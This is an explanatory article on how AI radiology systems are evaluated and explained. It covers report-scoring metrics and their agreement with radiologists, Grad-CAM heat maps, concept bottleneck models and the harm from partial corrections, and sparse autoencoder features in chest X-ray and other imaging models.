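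The metric is more lenient about details. A significant error in a detail, such as the wrong side, adds a penalty of 0.5, and a finding of weight w earns w² / (w + 0.5). A tension pneumothorax on the wrong side still gets 0.67 of a point. Baharoon and colleagues defend partial credit by arguing that the draft directs a radiologist to the problem. That makes sense if the radiologist checks the image, but the credit would be far too generous if anyone acted on the draft without checking it.

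CRIMSON ignores normal findings because radiologists differ in how many they mention. But sometimes a normal finding answers the doctor's question. If a doctor orders a CT to look for a blood clot in the lungs, "no pulmonary embolism" may be the most important sentence in the report. RadMatch, published in September 2026, keeps such statements. It extracts the findings from both reports, matches them, compares ten attributes such as side, size and certainty, and grades each error as critical, urgent, notable or routine. Leaving "no pulmonary embolism" out of that CT report counts as a critical error. RadMatch's main result is the number of errors graded above routine.

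### How closely the scores agree with radiologists

Researchers validate these metrics on reports in which radiologists have counted the errors. The best-known collection is the *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset* (Yu, Endo and colleagues, 2023). Six radiologists compared 200 candidate reports with the reference reports for 50 chest X-ray studies. They sorted the errors into the six types that GREEN later adopted and marked each one as significant or insignificant.

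The usual measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of candidates. It is 1 if the metric and the radiologists always agree on which candidate is worse, and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.35 means they agree on about 68% of pairs, and a tau of 0.79 means about 90%. Ostmeier and colleagues calculated these figures on ReXVal, using the radiologists' total error counts:

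| Metric | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 |
| GREEN score | 0.63 |
| Number of errors counted by GREEN | 0.79 |

BLEU does better here than you might expect from the pneumothorax example, probably because radiologists reuse stock phrases, so reports with similar content often share wording. RadCliQ had an advantage because its developers fitted the formula to these same 200 candidates. GREEN's simple error count does better than the GREEN score, partly because the radiologists were also counting errors.

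ReXVal's candidates are existing reports on other scans, picked because they resembled the reference. Their mistakes come from describing the wrong patient, and an AI system may make different ones. Later datasets use other kinds of candidates. In *RadEval*, Xu and Zhang (2025) released one with more than 450 significant errors marked by experts. Corbière and colleagues built MetricEval-BodyCT, the first public CT collection with individually marked errors, and tested RadMatch on four datasets.

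| Dataset | Candidates | Origin of the candidates | RadMatch's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | 200 | Existing reports on other scans | 0.79 |
| RadEval's expert dataset | 624 | Three report-writing models | 0.52 |
| RadPref, released with CRIMSON | 200 | A mixture of AI drafts, existing reports and edited reports | 0.63 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT | 300 | CT reports rewritten by a language model, with errors added | 0.45 |

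The ReXVal figure is for all errors and the others are for significant errors only. RadMatch had the highest agreement of the published metrics in each comparison. Even so, the drop from 0.79 to 0.52 on reports that AI models actually wrote suggests developers should not rely on ReXVal alone.

Radiologists also disagree with each other. On ReXVal, two radiologists' counts of significant errors differed by an average of 0.83 per report. On the CT dataset, radiologists' agreement was 0.69 for all errors but only 0.40 for significant ones. The researchers had meant every error they added to be significant, but the radiologists rated only 29% of the errors they found as significant. RadMatch's 0.45 is therefore level with human agreement on significant errors, which is itself low.

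Breaking a report into findings does not by itself bring a metric closer to radiologists. When Corbière and colleagues just asked the same language model for the number of significant errors, its agreement with radiologists was about as good. The longer method's advantage is that people can check it. Three radiologists reviewed RadMatch's decisions on 60 studies and confirmed 98.5% of its matches and 93.6% of the errors it had counted. They were less satisfied with its grading, and downgraded 25 of the 100 errors it had graded as significant.

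### Clinical terms and clinical value

A score based on clinical terms can still be a poor measure of clinical value. Baharoon and colleagues divided ReXVal into four groups of 50 candidate reports and compared each metric with the radiologists' counts of significant errors. In three of the four groups, BLEU agreed with those counts better than CheXbert did, although CheXbert compares diagnoses and BLEU compares only words. The groups were small and two of the three gaps were narrow, but CheXbert's medical labels gave it no reliable advantage.

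CRIMSON and RadMatch come closer to measuring clinical value because they account for severity and the reason for the scan, but they can still only estimate what an error would lead to. The effect of an omitted nodule on treatment may depend on whether the patient's doctor already knows about it, or on an earlier scan that the software never receives. RadSEM deletes comparisons with earlier scans before scoring, even though Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation* that models without access to those scans often invent such comparisons. RadSEM also excludes the impression, so a draft could list every finding correctly, fail to say that the patient needs urgent care, and still get full marks.

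Scoring methods can also mistake harmless differences in style for errors. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 200 pairs of reports with a significant error and 200 with only harmless differences. GPT-5.1, given both reports in a single prompt, recognised 98.5% of the significant errors but accepted only 42.5% of the harmless differences. The figures were 91.5% and 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 75% and 80.5% for CRIMSON. These language models are about a year old, and newer ones may be better. If developers train a report-writing model with a metric that penalises harmless rewording, it will learn to copy the style of the reference reports.

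All of these metrics also treat the reference report as correct, so if the AI reports a real abnormality that the radiologist missed or left out, it counts as a false finding. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* puts the everyday discrepancy rate in radiologists' reports at 3% to 5%.

### Why developers still need automatic scores

Having radiologists compare every draft with its reference would be too slow. *ReXrank* (2024), a public ranking of report-writing systems, started with 16 models, and developers want a new result each time they change one. RadMatch needs about 0.6 seconds per chest X-ray report when it processes many at once on two consumer graphics cards, so it could score 10,000 drafts in under two hours. Its agreement with radiologists was also fairly stable, varying by no more than 0.017 over five runs.

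Even an imperfect score can expose large faults. Corbière and colleagues used RadMatch to compare 13 CT models with a fixed report that called everything normal. Across four datasets, 38 of the 41 results were significantly worse than the fixed report, mainly because the models added more false findings than correct ones. One model reported a hysterectomy (removal of the womb) in 86% of the scans whose reference report described a prostate.

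Some of the apparently false findings could be real ones that the radiologist left out. But on two of the datasets, between 43% and 69% of them would have to be harmless or correct for even the closest model to match the fixed report. Chest X-ray models did better. On one large hospital dataset, the best of them made 2.08 significant errors per report, compared with 2.53 for the fixed report. Someone still has to find and correct those errors, so the counts don't show whether such a draft saves a radiologist any time.

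## Heat maps and what they leave out

Radiologists who receive a score or a flag usually want to know which part of the scan produced it. The most common explanation is a heat map, also called a saliency map, which most of the people Ketabi surveyed wanted. A heat map can direct a radiologist to a suspicious spot, but the calculation that produces it discards most of what a colleague would mention.

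### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

The best-known method is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It explains convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of pattern detectors. Each detector produces a feature map, a small grid of numbers that are high wherever the detector's pattern appears. The network learns the patterns during training, and many of them have no name in radiology.

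For a chest X-ray that the network has scored for pneumothorax, the software works as follows.

1. It takes the feature maps from the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are complex but the grid still records roughly where they are.
2. For every number in every feature map, it calculates a gradient, which is how fast the pneumothorax score would change if that number rose slightly.
3. It averages the gradients within each feature map to get a weight. A positive weight means that the pattern raises the score.
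4. It multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the results together, cell by cell.
5. It sets negative totals to zero, because the map is meant to show only evidence for pneumothorax.
6. It enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray, blends the values between cells and adds colour.

In symbols, steps 2 to 5 are:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

heat map = ReLU(Σ αₖ · Aₖ)

Here y is the pneumothorax score, Aₖ is feature map k, αₖ is its weight and Z is the number of cells in the map. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

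Suppose there are only two feature maps, each with four cells. The gradients for map 1 are 0.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6, so its weight is 0.5. The gradients for map 2 are −0.2, −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4, so its weight is −0.5.

| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Upper right | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Lower left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower right | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

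The upper right of the X-ray turns red, the lower right gets a fainter colour and the left side stays clear.

Real grids are larger but still coarse. A typical Grad-CAM grid has 14 by 14 cells, so on an X-ray 35 cm wide, each cell is 2.5 cm wide. The smooth edges of the coloured patch come from the blending in step 6 and do not match the edge of anything in the lung.

Perturbation methods instead measure influence by changing the image. In occlusion, the software covers one patch at a time, runs the network again and records how far the score falls. LIME hides many combinations of regions and fits a simple formula to estimate how much each region contributes. These methods test the network more directly, but they are slow. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022) reports times of 0.6 seconds per brain scan for Grad-CAM and about 16 minutes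 for occlusion. The score may also change because a blank square in the middle of a lung is unlike anything in the training images, rather than because the square hid a disease.

### The right region for the wrong reason

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore also show a drain, and a network can get a good AUC by detecting the tube. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) lists this among the shortcuts researchers have found in chest X-ray models. Such a model would be least reliable for the patients who need it most, those who have no drain because nobody has noticed their pneumothorax.

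A heat map might not reveal the problem, because the drain often ends close to the trapped air and a coarse red patch could cover both. In the worked example, the finished heat map would be identical whether map 1 responded to the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung or to the wall of a plastic tube. Step 4 adds all the feature maps together, so the result doesn't show which pattern raised the score. A red patch over the drain would look right to a radiologist, unlike one over the marker on a portable film.

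Developers can detect this shortcut by testing the model separately on X-rays with and without drains. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) built a system that detects both pneumothorax and drains, and reported similar performance in the two groups. They also used it to find cases of pneumothorax that had been missed in a large collection of X-rays.

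The heat map also omits evidence against the diagnosis. In the example, the upper left cell lowered the score by more than the lower right cell raised it, but step 5 removed the upper left cell's contribution. A skin fold can look like the edge of a collapsed lung, and a colleague could explain why this line is not a skin fold. If the model scores another diagnosis, the software can draw a second map for it, but two red patches in the same place would not explain why one score was higher.

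### How often the map points to the finding

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists on ten types of chest finding. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings for comparison. The researchers measured overlap (the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover) and hit rate (how often the hottest point of the map, or the point a radiologist chose, fell inside the reference outline).

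Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its overlap averaged 27% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76% for overlap and 66% for hit rate. Small and irregularly shaped findings had the worst maps, as you would expect from such a coarse grid. Grad-CAM beat the radiologists on overlap for atelectasis and consolidation, which often cover larger areas.

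A high AUC did not guarantee an accurate heat map. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the model had an AUC of 0.97, but its maps had a hit rate of only 36%. Saporta and colleagues point out that a miss may occur because the model used the wrong part of the image or because the map misrepresents a model that used the right part. In the second case, a hospital could reject a sound model because of a bad map.

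Heat maps still do worse than radiologists in newer tests. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used the same radiologist benchmark and got a Grad-CAM hit rate of 57.5% with a convolutional network, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. The rate varied widely between findings. It was 96% for an enlarged heart at the hospital that supplied the training images, but 5% for pleural thickening (thickening of the lung's lining) at two hospitals in Hanoi, so a single average would mislead a radiologist about both.

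### Whether a sensible map means a correct prediction

Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether heat maps could identify wrong flags. For each flag, they calculated how strongly the heat was concentrated in the chest rather than the background, neck or arms. They compared this with the model's confidence, measured by how far its score was above the cut-off.

In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were false. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred heat maps reduced it to 50.3%. At the training hospital, selecting by heat map slightly raised the share of false flags, from 63.6% to 64.8%. Adding the heat map measure to the confidence measures never meaningfully improved error detection.

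One reason is that a confident false alarm also comes from strong evidence inside the chest. Chapagai and colleagues show that, for this type of network, the values in the map before step 5 removes the negatives add up to the model's score, apart from fixed constants. A high score and a convincing map are therefore the same evidence shown in two ways, so a radiologist should not treat the map as a second opinion.

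The test was crude, because a map can lie entirely within the chest and still mark the wrong lung. A radiologist would notice that mistake. The study rules out one automatic check, but it included no readers, so it doesn't show how well a person could do.

Jin and colleagues asked five neurosurgical residents and one neurosurgical fellow to rate heat maps from 16 methods for a model that grades brain tumours. The doctors' agreement was only 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers observed that the doctors tended to assume the maps were completely faithful, and accepted or rejected the model's suggestion based on whether the map looked plausible.

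To test that assumption, Jin and colleagues trained another network on artificial tumour images and established which MRI sequence it relied on. The doctors had given their highest average rating, 0.7 out of 1, to a method called SmoothGrad. On the sequence the new network relied on, only 3% of SmoothGrad's heat fell on the tumour, compared with 49% for the best method. The doctors had rated maps from a different network and very few scans, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to trust a map because doctors rate it highly.

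For brain MRI, the heat map also left out which sequence had influenced the model's grade. One doctor reported spending 90% of the reading time on a single sequence, the one taken after an injection of contrast dye. But the model combined four sequences at its first layer, so Grad-CAM could produce only one map for all four.

### Testing faithfulness

In a deletion test, software removes the regions a heat map ranks highest and measures how quickly the model's confidence falls. The result depends on how the software removes them. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared saliency methods on breast MRI. Blacking out patches in the order Grad-CAM ranked them gave an average model confidence of 0.347, hardly lower than the 0.355 for a random order. Making the network ignore the patches instead gave 0.336 for Grad-CAM's order and 0.512 for a random order.

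The black patches probably disrupted the model wherever they fell. The second result is better evidence and suggests that Grad-CAM identifies regions that influence the output. The model classified only 57% of the scans correctly, so the ranking of methods may not hold for more accurate models.

Developers can also train a network to produce tidier maps, but these may be no more faithful. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) did this with brain tumour scans in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. The hit rate, the share of cases in which the map's hottest point fell on the tumour, rose from 27% to 36%, but of three faithfulness measures, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. For pituitary tumours, both versions of the model were right more than 94% of the time, yet their hit rates were below 13%. Those maps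 may accurately show what the model used, since earlier work on this dataset had shown that a model can predict the tumour type from other parts of the image.

### Four criteria for judging a heat map

FDA researchers proposed a more complete test in *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025). They demonstrated it on a lesion detector and 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion at a known position. They compared two methods related to Grad-CAM. Ablation CAM removes parts of the model to measure how much each contributes to the prediction, while Eigen CAM extracts the main pattern across the feature maps.

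| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the map stay similar after a small change to the image? | Maps varied with radiation dose and rotation, even while the model's accuracy stayed stable |
| Plausibility | Does the map mark the lesion? | Ablation CAM did better |
| Fidelity, or faithfulness | Does the map reflect what drives the model's output? | Ablation CAM did better |
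| Usefulness | Do doctors perform the task better or faster with the map? | No test with doctors |

The framework sets no pass marks, because Lago and colleagues expect these to differ between applications. They recommend testing in the order of the table, so that doctors spend time only on maps that have passed the first three criteria. But if a model relies on a marker outside the breast, a faithful map will fail the plausibility test, even though it is the map a developer most needs to see. Developers should therefore test faithfulness whether or not a map looks plausible.

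Usefulness is also the criterion researchers test least. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* covered 14 studies and found none that measured how explanations affected readers or their workflow.

### When a heat map helps

Gulum, Trombley and colleagues (2024) measured readers' performance in *Why Are Explainable AI Methods for Prostate Lesion Detection Rated Poorly by Radiologists?* Ten radiologists looked for lesions on prostate MRI with and without heat maps, then rated the methods from 1 to 5. Average usefulness ratings ranged from 2.0 for SHAP, which divides credit for the model's score among parts of the image, to 3.8 for a version of LIME. Grad-CAM averaged 3.1.

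The radiologists disliked maps with scattered specks of colour and maps that covered only part of a lesion. They also complained that maps often highlighted prostatitis, an inflammation of the prostate, instead of the lesion. A red patch cannot show whether the model mistook the inflammation for a tumour or used it as a clue.

Yet some radiologists found lesions they had missed before seeing the map. Detection improved with SHAP, despite its low rating, and got worse with SmoothGrad. Each radiologist saw only four images per method, so these differences are uncertain. Because the researchers also hid the model's prediction, the study tested the maps more as detection aids than as explanations.

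A heat map is most useful when it shows the radiologist where to look again and the radiologist decides from the scan. If the map covers the top of the left lung, the radiologist can look there for the edge of a collapsed lung. If the radiologist finds only a drain, they can reject the flag, even though the map did not show that the model had relied on the drain.

This works only if the radiologist can recognise the finding once directed to it. A map for a model that predicts next year's cancer risk may point to tissue that looks normal, which leaves the radiologist nothing to confirm. The map also needs a good hit rate for the specific finding, preferably measured at the hospital that will use it. Otherwise it will direct the radiologist to the wrong place. Saporta and colleagues warn that misplaced maps could worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without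 independent checking.

The radiologist still has to read the areas without colour, since the model may have missed something there. Colour in an odd place doesn't prove a false alarm, because the map itself may be wrong. Such a map is worth reporting to the developer, who can collect similar cases and test whether the model relies on a shortcut.

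## Explanations built from named findings

A heat map cannot show whether a model responded to a collapsed lung or to the chest drain beside it. A concept-based explanation accounts for a prediction using features that people have named, such as "consolidation" or "spiculated margin". This is close to what radiologists told Ketabi and colleagues they wanted, which was predictions based on relevant imaging features. However, most models do not store information under such names.

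### Why a model's features have no clinical names

Inside a network, an image becomes a long list of numbers called activations. Training adjusts the network to make its outputs accurate. It does not require any single activation to match a finding that radiologists have named, and one activation may respond to several unrelated things.

*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) explains this with the superposition hypothesis, which treats the list of activations as a point in space and each concept as a direction. The network fits in far more concepts than the space has dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. The overlap causes little confusion inside the network because any one image contains only a few of the concepts.

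Suppose a tiny network has two activations. A pacemaker pushes them in the direction (1, 0), a pleural effusion in the direction (0, 1) and an enlarged heart in the direction (0.7, 0.7). The first activation rises for both a pacemaker and an enlarged heart, so neither finding alone describes it. Researchers therefore look for the directions that correspond to findings instead of naming each activation.

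### Testing a direction learned from examples

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors, which work on a trained model without retraining it. A researcher could use them to test whether a pneumonia model uses consolidation.

1. Collect some X-rays that show consolidation and a random set for comparison.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
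3. Train a simple classifier to draw a flat boundary between the two sets. The concept activation vector, v, points straight across the boundary towards the consolidation examples.
4. Calculate how fast the pneumonia score, h, changes when the activations of another X-ray move slightly in that direction.

The result of step 4 is the sensitivity:

S = ∇h · v

Here ∇h is the gradient of the score with respect to the activations. If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. S is positive, so a little more "consolidation" would raise this patient's pneumonia score.

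The TCAV score is the share of X-rays in a class for which S is positive. A score of 0.9 for pneumonia means that a small step in the consolidation direction raises the model's pneumonia score for 90% of the pneumonia X-rays. The TCAV score doesn't measure the size of that increase. It also describes the model's behaviour across a whole class, while a radiologist usually wants an explanation for one patient.

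Even a random set of images produces a direction. Kim and colleagues retrain the classifier many times, typically 500, with different random images, and keep the concept only if its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5. This removes meaningless directions, but a direction can pass the test and still be misnamed. When they learned a direction from photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked first. Similarly, a "pneumothorax" direction learned from patients with chest drains could partly represent the drains, and it would pass the test because the drains are present in every training run.

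### Predicting the findings first

A concept bottleneck model has the names built in. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the prediction into two steps:

findings = g(image)

diagnosis = f(findings)

The second step never receives the image, so the model has to base its diagnosis on the findings. The training images need labels for both the findings and the diagnosis.

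Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two steps. In the independent version, f learns from the correct findings. In the sequential version, f learns from the findings that g predicts, mistakes included. The joint version trains both steps together to minimise a combined loss:

loss = error in the diagnosis + λ · error in the findings

A small λ lets the model distort the findings if that improves the diagnosis.

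"Concept Bottleneck Models" tested the design on knee X-rays, predicting the severity of osteoarthritis from ten findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The sequential and joint versions had an average error of 0.42 grades, slightly better than the 0.44 of a standard network. On photographs of 200 bird species, the standard network was wrong 17.5% of the time, compared with 19.9% for the joint version and 24.0% for the independent one. The knee predictions lost no accuracy, probably because radiologists use those same findings to assign the grade. A bottleneck is likely to reduce accuracy more when the named concepts cover less of the information the task requires.

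The knee experiment also showed a limit of naming findings after a network is trained, since a concept activation vector is little use if the network never learned the concept. When Koh and colleagues used a linear formula to read the ten findings from the standard network's activations, the average error was 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck models.

### Correcting a finding

A radiologist can override one of a bottleneck model's findings, and the model then recalculates the diagnosis. A hypothetical breast ultrasound model, for example, uses three BI-RADS descriptors. It gives each descriptor a value from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), multiplies it by a weight, adds the results to a starting value of −3 and converts the total to a probability with the sigmoid function.

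| | Weight | Model's value | Contribution | Contribution after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular shape | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Taller than wide | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Starting value | | | −3 | −3 |
| Total | | | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| Probability of cancer | | | 35% | 80% |

The model has missed the spikes around the mass. The radiologist sees them and changes the margin's value from 0.2 to 1, a correction that a heat map over the mass would not have allowed. The change adds (1 − 0.2) · 2.5 = 2 to the total, and with a cut-off of 50%, the diagnosis changes from benign to malignant.

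### XpertXAI

*Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) describes XpertXAI, a bottleneck model that uses 17 concepts chosen by a radiologist. The concepts include "mass", "consolidation" and "irregular hilum" (the hilum is where the airways and blood vessels enter the lung). The model classifies chest X-rays as healthy or as showing lung cancer, pneumonia, pneumothorax, pleural effusion or an enlarged heart.

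Labelling findings by hand is a large part of the work of building a bottleneck model. In this study, a consultant radiologist took about 20 minutes to list the concepts, and software then searched written reports for matching phrases, skipping findings that the report ruled out. This produced labels for 35,893 X-rays. A network predicts the concepts, and a decision tree uses them to choose the diagnosis. A radiologist using the system sees the two highest-scoring concepts.

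The researchers compared XpertXAI with a standard network (InceptionV3), a bottleneck model that learns its concepts from reports without an expert (XCBs), and a model that writes reports (CXR-LLaVA).

| Model | F1 for the diagnosis | F1 for the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| XpertXAI | 0.866 | 0.842 |
| XCBs | 0.792 | 0.799 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.740 | No concepts |
| CXR-LLaVA | Not reported | 0.658 |

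A radiologist with more than ten years' experience also rated the explanations for 40 X-rays with lung cancer and 20 healthy ones, from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). Heat maps from Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP mostly scored 0, often because they highlighted clear lung or areas outside the lungs. XCBs often scored 2 or 3 on the cancers but reported findings that weren't there on healthy scans. XpertXAI scored 3 on every healthy scan and most of the cancers. The radiologist's only complaint was that it sometimes confused masses with nodules, which radiologists distinguish by size.

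One person's ratings of 60 X-rays are weak evidence, and the accuracy figures should also be read with caution. InceptionV3's F1 of 0.740 is higher than both its precision (0.555) and its recall (0.731), which is impossible if all three use the same averaging. The same team retested the models with revised labels and 11 concepts in Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*. XpertXAI's F1 was then 0.680 and InceptionV3's was 0.612, so XpertXAI still led, but by about half as much as before.

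Some of XpertXAI's explanations also add little because they repeat the diagnosis, such as "effusion" for pleural effusion or "enlarged heart" for an enlarged heart. More seriously, the display shows the concepts the network predicted with the highest confidence, whether or not the decision tree used them. A radiologist could therefore read "opacities" as a reason for the diagnosis when that concept had no effect.

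The 2026 model, XpertCausal, ranks concepts by how much they contributed to the diagnosis. It also reasons from diseases to the findings they cause:

P(finding) = 1 − (1 − background rate) · Π(1 − strength of link)

The symbol Π means to multiply the terms for all the diseases present. If consolidation has a background rate of 5% and a link of 0.7 with pneumonia, a patient with pneumonia alone has a 1 − 0.95 · 0.3 = 71.5% chance of showing it. The model then uses Bayes' rule to infer the diseases from the findings. A radiologist decided which links it could use. This raised the F1 to 0.711 and cut the calibration error from 0.025 to 0.008. When the researchers selected the links with software instead, pneumothorax was linked to "unremarkable" with a strength of 0.46, which makes no clinical sense.

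### Findings that are named but wrong

A model may recognise concepts poorly even when the list of concepts is sensible. The concept predictor in the 2026 study had an AUC of 0.91 for "unremarkable" but only 0.72 for consolidation. For an irregular hilum, its accuracy was 90% but its AUC was only 0.73, probably because the finding is rare and a model can be right most of the time by predicting "absent".

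Labels taken from reports introduce further errors because reports often mention consolidation that experts do not mark when they see only the image, as with the Cambridge X-rays. Hand labelling avoids this but is expensive. In *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a breast radiologist and a sonographer separately described the breast masses in a large set of ultrasound images, and a more senior reader settled their disagreements.

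If the screen says "consolidation" and the lung is clear, a radiologist can at least see the mistake.

### Incomplete lists and leakage

Some errors never appear on the screen. If the list of concepts leaves out something the diagnosis depends on, the model either loses accuracy or passes the missing information on in another way, which researchers call leakage.

Suppose a jointly trained pneumonia model has learned that patients with portable X-rays are sicker, but "portable" is not on its list of findings. It could give consolidation a value of 0.97 on portable films and 0.91 on others. Both count as "present" to the radiologist, but the second step can use the difference. The explanation then names a real finding, while part of the score comes from the type of machine. The 2025 paper *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* describes a clinical example in which a model has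 concepts only for a local biopsy and learns to encode in them whether the cancer has spread.

Independent training removes much of the incentive, because the second step learns from the correct findings and has no hidden differences to exploit. It may also reduce accuracy, since it had a higher error rate than joint training in the bird results. A hybrid model instead passes the unnamed information through a separate channel alongside the named findings. This can recover the accuracy, but the named findings then explain only part of the diagnosis. If the second step adds up contributions, as in the ultrasound example, the developer could at least show how much of the total came from the unnamed channel.

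### Corrections that make the diagnosis worse

The ultrasound model can make two mistakes that partly offset each other. For a cancer with a spiculated margin and an oval shape, it might wrongly give irregular shape a value of 0.9 and spiculated margin a value of 0.2, producing a probability of 35%. If the radiologist corrects only the shape, the total falls by 1.8 and the probability drops to 8%. The correction is accurate, but it removes the error that was partly making up for the low margin value. Correcting both values gives a probability of 40%.

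Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, define the harm of correcting a set of findings as the resulting increase in average error. They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large in a hybrid model, even one that comes very close to meeting two conditions earlier work proposed as safeguards. The conditions are that the unnamed channel holds the information missing from the list of findings, and that information about each named finding stays in that finding's own value. The diagnosis depends on both the findings and the unnamed channel, so changing one while leaving the other fixed can move the error elsewhere instead of removing it.

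A busy radiologist will probably correct one or two findings and leave the rest, and such partial corrections can increase the model's error. Verghese and colleagues propose penalizing the model during training whenever an additional correction increases the error. In their experiments, this greatly reduced the harm from partial corrections.

Lai and colleagues show why less harm does not necessarily mean better diagnoses. They separate the corrections that hurt from those that help:

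error after correction = error before correction + harm − gain

Corrections can't harm a model that ignores them, but they can't improve it either. A breast ultrasound experiment compared models trained to do well on the average correction with models trained for the worst one, starting both from the same initial predictions. Worst-case training reduced the harm from corrections but reduced the gain by more in all 21 comparisons. The penalty from Verghese and colleagues was also tested on bird photographs with 80 different lists of concepts. It reduced the harm for every list but also made the predictions worse for every list, mostly before any corrections were made.

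The corrections in these ultrasound experiments came from stored expert labels, so the results don't account for mistakes a radiologist might make when correcting the model. A hospital considering such a model should ask for its error rate before correction and after one or two corrections, because a low figure for harm from corrections could mean that the model hardly responds to them.

### Splitting activations into features and naming them later

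A sparse autoencoder needs no list of findings in advance. It is a small network that rewrites a model's activations, x, as a much longer list of features, h, most of which are zero for any one image:

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σh

W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are numbers learned in training. The first term of the loss makes the reconstruction, x̂, match the original activations, and the second keeps most features at zero. In the tiny network with two activations, an autoencoder with three features could ideally have one each for the pacemaker, the effusion and the enlarged heart. The formula doesn't name the features, so researchers have to name them afterwards.

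Abdulaal and colleagues split the activations of a chest X-ray model into 49,152 features. For each feature, a language model read the reports of the X-rays that activated it most and wrote a description. To report on a new X-ray, a language model combined the descriptions of its active features. A radiologist reviewed 165 sentences from 30 reports and made 7% fewer edits to this system's sentences than to those of the other systems. This review tests the finished reports more than the feature descriptions. The researchers tested two features directly, one for a pacemaker and one for an enlarged heart. When they changed each feature and had an image generator draw the result, the pacemaker or enlargement appeared or disappeared as expected.

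In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o name nearly all of the 16,384 features of MAIRA-2, a model that drafts chest X-ray reports. They then used a second prompt to test whether each name alone was enough to predict which new samples would activate the feature. Only 288 features (1.8%) had an F1 above 0.75, while 7,500 (46%) were below 0.5, the level expected from guessing. Many of the names that failed sounded clinical, such as "Comparison of current imaging findings to prior studies." GPT-4o worked from text without the X-rays, so some of these features may have a clear meaning that is not apparent from the text.

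An easier test gave better results. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, used CT and MRI images and had a language model name the 100 most consistent features from each of two vision models. A second call to the same language model picked the right name out of five for 83 features from one model and 70 from the other, compared with 20 expected by chance. The wrong options were names of randomly chosen features, so even a vague name like "abdominal CT" could be correctly picked over one about a knee. No expert checked the names, and the scans showed only normal anatomy, so the study cannot show whether such features correspond to disease.

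Wesp and colleagues also ran a control with an untrained network that had random weights. The autoencoder reconstructed the network's activations well, explaining up to 91.5% of their variation, but its features were of little use for recognising anatomy. A developer who reports only accurate reconstruction has not shown that the features mean anything.

*Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) used marked mammograms instead of a language model to find features related to masses and suspicious calcifications. In the examples shown, seven of the top ten calcification features were strongly active inside the marked area. The match was much weaker over the whole dataset. The best of the ten reached 0.28 on a location score where 1 is perfect, and three scored below 0.01. Keeping only about ten features nearly preserved the original AUC in several tests, and switching off more than ten made it fall sharply,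 so these features influence the output. But one feature that was active with and without calcifications responded to the background. Switching off a group of features can show that the model depends on them, but not that their names are right.

### Testing a name by intervening

A label is plausible if it describes the images that activate a feature. To test whether the concept is also faithful, a researcher predicts how changing it should affect the output, then changes it and checks the result. Raising the activation of "pleural effusion" in a report-writing model should add a mention of an effusion to the draft without changing the rest, and lowering it should remove one.

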